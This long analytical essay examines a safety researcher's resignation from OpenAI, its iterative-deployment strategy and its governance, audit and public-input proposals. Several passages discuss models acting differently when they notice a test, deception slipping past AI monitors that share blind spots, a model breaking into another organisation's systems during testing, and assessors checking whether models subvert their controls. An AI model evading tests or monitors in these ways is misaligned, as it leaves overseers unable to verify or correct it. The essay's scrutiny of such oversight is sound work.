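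OpenAI's leaders had already conceded a good deal about the size of the problem. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, wrote in a September blog post that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, Axios reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive, backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for the industry to slow down. In late October he discussed the difficulty of sandboxing superhuman models, which *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) described as an unsolved safety dilemma. Robinson and his former employers therefore disagree less about the danger than about whether OpenAI can be trusted to set its own speed.

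### The case for learning from use

Altman had defended the general approach in August, in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. He rejected a simple division between people who favour speed and people who favour safety, and wanted to improve safety through experience in the real world, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), a Chinese transcript with commentary. He had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly when it appeared in 2023, but admitted three years later that he had misjudged the speed, because people and companies kept to their old habits. Planning alone falls short because OpenAI's safety planners could also fail to foresee how people will use its products.

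Robinson's own doubts about testing support this defence. If a model behaves differently when it notices a test, more months of testing may reveal little, and ordinary use may be the only way to see how it really behaves. A company that releases a system gradually can at least learn this while few people depend on it. Robinson's best answer is that the company then learns it only when the model is already able to do harm. That is tolerable if the model's worst failure is small, but if it might do irreversible damage, he wanted a way to verify its behaviour first.

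Everyday use is also an unreliable way to find rare faults. In October, engineers rushed to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. In his Cheeky Pint interview, Altman spoke of flaws that had gone unfound through 20 years of everyday use, until a deliberate search with the help of AI models uncovered them. The rare, severe failures that worry Robinson may likewise stay hidden in ordinary use until it is too late.

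Former colleagues disagreed about this. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, thought iterative deployment might have made sense in the days of GPT-3, a text model from 2020, but no longer did. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator, told him that he should have no regrets because it had been a great success. 新智元 reported both views. They conflict less than they seem to, because Roon's evidence is from the past, and a method that succeeded with weak systems can become reckless as capability rises, which is Robinson's concern.

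### The cancelled launch and its successor

In the week of Robinson's essay, OpenAI called off the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin reported. This is the best evidence against a crude version of Robinson's case, in which OpenAI releases everything and fixes it later. OpenAI accepted the embarrassment of cancelling on the eve of its developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

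By November a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in public use, and Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. So the cancellation delayed the next model only by weeks. Such a short delay is reasonable if OpenAI had found and fixed a specific fault, but worrying if it had only trained a model that did better on the same tests, because Robinson was concerned about models that pass such tests. OpenAI decided for itself that the new model could be released, whereas in aviation an outside authority would have to be satisfied that the fault was gone before the aircraft flew.

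### Objections to the messenger

Robinson is not a technical researcher, so Apollo's evidence on how well a model recognises a test is better than his word. But he did not need technical training to see how launches crowded out other work or who his colleagues were. Joshua Achiam, who spent nearly nine years at OpenAI and was its head of mission alignment, called him clear-headed and free of ideology. Achiam also endorsed Robinson's central criticism, that safety practices that were adequate a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents.

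Others discount criticism from former employees of AI companies because the companies paid them. Pay can explain why someone stayed for three and a half years, and it is fair to ask why Robinson was still recruiting for his team on 10 September, less than a month before he left. But his pay does not show that he overstated how long the alarm went unanswered. Someone who no longer needs the salary is freer to speak, and if he still holds shares, his criticism could cost him money.

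Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, after resigning. Some people see the series of public resignations as an organised campaign for regulation, and he may have disclosed this to address that suspicion. 新智元 instead connected his departure with OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers over an alleged leak. His essay appeared two days after news of the dismissals, but Bot Mutiny noted that TechCrunch reported no connection between the two.

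In Talking Points Memo, Marshall worried that Robinson had absorbed his employer's assumptions, partly because of how Robinson and Klein talked about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". Robinson's change of mind after 2023 could reflect what he saw at OpenAI or the influence of the people around him there, and an outsider has no good way to separate the two. Marshall saw a case for strict safety rules whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or the people building it are just sloppy.

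### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who also works at OpenAI, pointed out that aviation learned its safety lessons from terrible accidents. The high-hazard industries that Robinson admires became safe partly through trial and error. Barak argued that this was no reason to carry on as before, because aviation had decades to learn, whereas AI has gone from the equivalent of the Wright brothers to carrying billions of passengers in a few years.

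Arvind Narayanan, who directs the Princeton centre where Robinson once worked, offered a different view of AI in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). He and Sayash Kapoor think AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that past experience can serve as a guide. If they are right, borrowing from other industries should work well, but there is less reason to share Robinson's fear of an unprecedented and irreversible failure.

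The hardest objection to borrowing from nuclear safety is that engineers know how nuclear plants fail. They can calculate what happens when a pump stops, and a reactor does not behave differently during an inspection. Nobody has a comparable theory of frontier models, as Robinson implicitly concedes by calling for new science. Some borrowed practices would still help, because an automatic shutdown or a well-sealed test environment can limit the damage even when nobody understands the cause.

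Redundancy is harder to transfer from nuclear plants to AI. If two safeguards each miss one failure in a hundred, and they fail independently, both will miss only one in ten thousand. But the second safeguard adds nothing against a deception that gets past both. OpenAI relies on AI models to monitor other AI models, and these may share blind spots. To count on the protection that layers give a nuclear plant, OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards fail for different reasons.

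## How much say the public gets in OpenAI's governance proposals

Robinson wanted pressure on AI companies to come from outside them. OpenAI had been involving some outsiders since the month he joined, first by asking members of the public for their views and later by proposing bigger roles for government evaluators and specialist auditors. *Voices in the Code* offers a standard for judging these efforts. It is about participatory oversight, which gives the people affected by a system a say in how experts design and check it. Of the book's four tools, participation gives people that say directly, while transparency, forecasting and auditing give them the facts they need to use it. Each OpenAI proposal can fairly be judged by who takes part, what they can change and who has to answer them.

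### The first experiments, 2023 to 2024

In May 2023 OpenAI's non-profit parent announced Democratic Inputs to AI, a programme of ten $100,000 grants for teams testing ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not bind it. In January 2024 it reported that people's opinions changed often and that those with poor internet access were hard to reach, and it set up a Collective Alignment team to continue the work.

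The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, ran a separate two-week exercise in June 2023. A demographically representative group of 1,000 Americans wrote and ranked endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, OpenAI agreed to join a roundtable and to consider and respond to the results.

That promise of a response had some value. Patients had no vote at the public meetings on kidneys either, but the planners had to face their objections, and they dropped the proposal. CIP's participants, however, were ranking general priorities, so they had no specific rule to object to. There is no good evidence that Robinson worked on this exercise or on the grants, although he joined OpenAI the month the grant programme opened.

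### The 2025 survey on the Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Early in 2025, OpenAI wrote that it wanted much broader public input on the document and had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. That August it published a fuller study, *Collective alignment* (2025), for which researchers recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

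OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree and showed participants four possible answers to each. Each participant worked through 5 to 20 prompts, ranking the answers, explaining the rankings and writing their own criteria for a good answer. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same answers according to the Spec.

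People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had previously trained the ranker on human preference data, and acknowledged that this probably affected how the ranker interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the Spec, which makes the 80% figure weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it looks.

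OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed edits. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and tested whether they made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher could infer that people would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But OpenAI wants to scale the process up, and a researcher cannot read millions of people's answers.

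The proposals then went to internal review, where OpenAI's staff made every final decision. They adopted some, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also wrote that public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, especially the platform-level rules at the top.

OpenAI had a serious reason for keeping that control. Participants judged answers one at a time, and a permissive rule that looks harmless in one conversation might allow political manipulation on a large scale. Robinson's book suggests a different remedy, giving people a forecast of those consequences and letting them argue about the trade-off. OpenAI did not do this or check with participants that the final proposals matched what they meant. It listed both gaps among the study's limitations and conceded that a heavily automated process might not seem legitimate.

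The survey did better on transparency. OpenAI released the data and described its method in enough detail for outsiders to criticise it. Robinson is not among the four core contributors named in the credits or the about thirty other people thanked there. OpenAI has since described collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms it is investing in "to help keep humanity in control". That is an ambitious goal for a process in which the company decides which of the public's suggestions to adopt.

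### From surveys to federal law

In 2026 OpenAI's proposals turned towards government. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April, covered the economic and political effects of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI asked for audits, incident reports, limits on how governments use AI, higher taxes on the largest capital gains, and "mechanisms for public input" on how models should behave. People can agree on public input in principle but still disagree about whom to invite and whether to follow their advice. Robinson is not publicly credited on the paper.

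OpenAI published its more detailed plan, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), in June. It proposes a national framework that would build on laws in California, New York and Illinois and rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the main provisions include evaluations for severe risks, published safety frameworks, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

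In the public policy agenda that accompanied the blueprint, OpenAI asked Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models and to create an "independent assessment ecosystem" of outside organisations qualified to check AI companies. If a comprehensive federal framework were in place, OpenAI would also support preemption, which means federal law would override state laws on the same frontier risks. OpenAI names only itself as the blueprint's author, so nothing links Robinson to it.

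The plan is strong on three of the book's four tools. Evaluations before release are a kind of forecasting, the published frameworks provide transparency, and outside assessors would do the auditing. The plan is weak on participation, because most people would have a say only through the politicians they elect. Preemption would reduce even that say, since state legislatures have written the laws that OpenAI wants to build on.

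The agenda's clearest example of direct consultation is Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. OpenAI wrote that every Stargate site has a community plan developed in consultation with local people, including on the site's design and energy sources. Local people might therefore influence how a data centre is powered, but this gives them no say over the models that run there.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint provision by provision. Its main worry was that Congress could override state laws before the federal replacement worked. Overriding them would take a single vote, whereas the federal system depends on tests, definitions and certified assessors that do not exist yet. The institute also pointed out that the blueprint doesn't define "severe risk", although the evaluation, whistleblower and liability provisions all depend on the term.

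Three months later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, partly addressed the worry about timing. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted. He endorsed four California bills, including one to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks and one to set standards for AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four, and Lehane attributed the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities.

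He also wanted companies to notify victims promptly in writing when a model breaks into another organisation's systems during development or testing. This would give people harmed by an AI system a right to an answer from the company responsible, which neither the survey nor the grants did.

### Embedded assessors

Federal audits would take years to set up, but OpenAI could let outsiders check its work immediately. On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and a similar pledge by Anthropic, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Ten days later the company published principles for outside assessors, which give OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

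OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists the first four assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Robinson had left about seven weeks earlier. His team worked on safety transparency, so he may have known of the plans, but no evidence links him to them.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to cheat on tasks.

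Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, but auditing a client that has tried to buy it puts it in an awkward position.

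Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read selected internal tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace.

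Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can approach the committee directly if that fails. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is part of the organisation being assessed, and Transluce has no regulator or outside arbitrator to appeal to.

Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee will get the full version. The restriction on internal models matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. The public could remain unaware of a dangerous model until OpenAI released it.

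Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, also bar it from publishing what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers when a redaction or a refusal to confirm something has weakened its conclusions. These terms are a real improvement on the arrangement METR (2026) disclosed in June, under which OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

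Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation can go far. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

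Mowshowitz was glad the programme existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but judged that it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees that it fell short and describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's. By the standards of Robinson's book, the programme is the closest OpenAI has come to a proper audit. However, the assessors are all specialists, and the people affected by the technology have no role beyond reading the published reports.

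| Proposal | Closest tool in the book | Who takes part | What they can change | Who must answer them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Inputs, 2023–24 | Participation | Ten funded teams and the people they recruited | Nothing directly | Nobody |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | Participation | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Parts of the Model Spec, if OpenAI's reviewers agree | Nobody, though OpenAI explained its decisions |
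| Federal framework, June 2026 | Forecasting and auditing | CAISI and certified assessors | What others know about a model, but not whether it comes out | The developer, who still decides on release |
| Embedded assessments, November 2026 | Auditing | Staff of four specialist organisations | OpenAI's safety work, if it accepts their findings | OpenAI, and then its foundation's safety committee |

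### Can elected government speak for the public?

OpenAI's best defence is that a company should not choose the public's representatives. A thousand survey participants have no mandate from anyone else, whereas members of Congress answer to voters, and a law would also bind OpenAI's competitors. Lehane admitted that AI companies now "largely set their own rules" and wanted "democratically accountable standards" instead. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) similarly argued that governments, workers, civil society and the public should shape AI's future, rather than any single company.

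The case also rests on expertise, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon takes specialists and sometimes classified computers, and would be hard to do in a public meeting. But OpenAI wants civilians in charge. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI preferred CAISI for the job, while the White House had chosen the National Security Agency. A civilian scientific body can probably tell the public more than an intelligence agency can.

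OpenAI's framework gives elected government little to decide. *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority* rules out a regulator that "approves or blocks deployments" and leaves those decisions with developers. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that a developer could release a model once a deadline passed, even if CAISI had not finished. The institute contrasted this with Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, which would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI could only describe a model's dangers, even if voters had elected a Congress that wanted the model kept off the market.

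OpenAI can answer that a company that makes the decision also bears responsibility for it, and that official approval might let the company blame the government. This argument works only if courts can hold companies liable for severe harm. The Institute found that the blueprint endorses liability in principle but doesn't set a workable standard for it.

Lehane's September essay went further than the June documents, calling for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop. He did not specify who would enforce them. If a government could, OpenAI would have given up much of its earlier objection to a regulator with the power to say no.

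Political donations also complicate the appeal to elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife have funded Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI regulation. OpenAI replied that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, that the company had given nothing to super PACs or candidates, and that no outside group spoke for it. The distinction is accurate, but a voter might reasonably suspect that the president's donations are connected to the company's interests.

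Consultation can matter even when the public has no power to decide. The kidney meetings were advisory, but they mattered because officials had proposed a particular rule and had to deal with the objections to it. Similarly, when a US agency proposes a binding rule, it must usually invite comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones, and a court can overturn the rule if it doesn't. OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate models without regulating their release, so this duty would do little to help people who object to a release. The lack of a regulator therefore hurts public participation as well as safety.

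### What Robinson's own position leaves for the public

The case Robinson made when he resigned would give more authority to professionals, and it has no obvious role for the public either. He called for regulation modeled on that of nuclear power and aviation, according to Talking Points Memo, and wanted AI companies to borrow expertise from the same industries. 凤凰网 reported that some readers praised him for treating safety as a discipline with its own literature and established practices.

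One reasonable explanation for Robinson's change of emphasis is that he still believes in participation but was addressing a different kind of question. The dispute over allocating kidneys was about values, but hardly anyone wants a model to escape its developers' control. The main problem is how to prevent an escape, and engineers know more about that than patients or voters do.

This explanation is incomplete, because "safe enough" is also a moral judgement. Someone has to decide how large a risk of disaster the public should accept in return for new medicines or cheaper software, and who bears the risk if the decision is wrong. A safety threshold can hide that choice, just as a kidney score can. Robinson came closest to addressing this with his anthill objection, which appealed to what other people want, but he does not seem to have proposed a way of asking them.

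Robinson's 2026 position narrows public participation but doesn't reject it. The nuclear comparison allows for some more public participation, since people living near a proposed American reactor can request a hearing on its licence. Robinson could have used that example to connect his book with his resignation.

Anthropic's June proposal is closer to Robinson's position than OpenAI's, because the Institute for Security and Technology likened its testing regime to the Federal Aviation Administration's. In Congress, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, in the same week as OpenAI's blueprint. In September Lehane wrote that several serious proposals on frontier safety were taking shape in Congress, though he didn't name them, and urged it to act before it adjourned. A bill would match Robinson's aviation approach only if it let a regulator keep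 an unsafe AI model off the market, and Robinson does not appear to have endorsed any particular bill.
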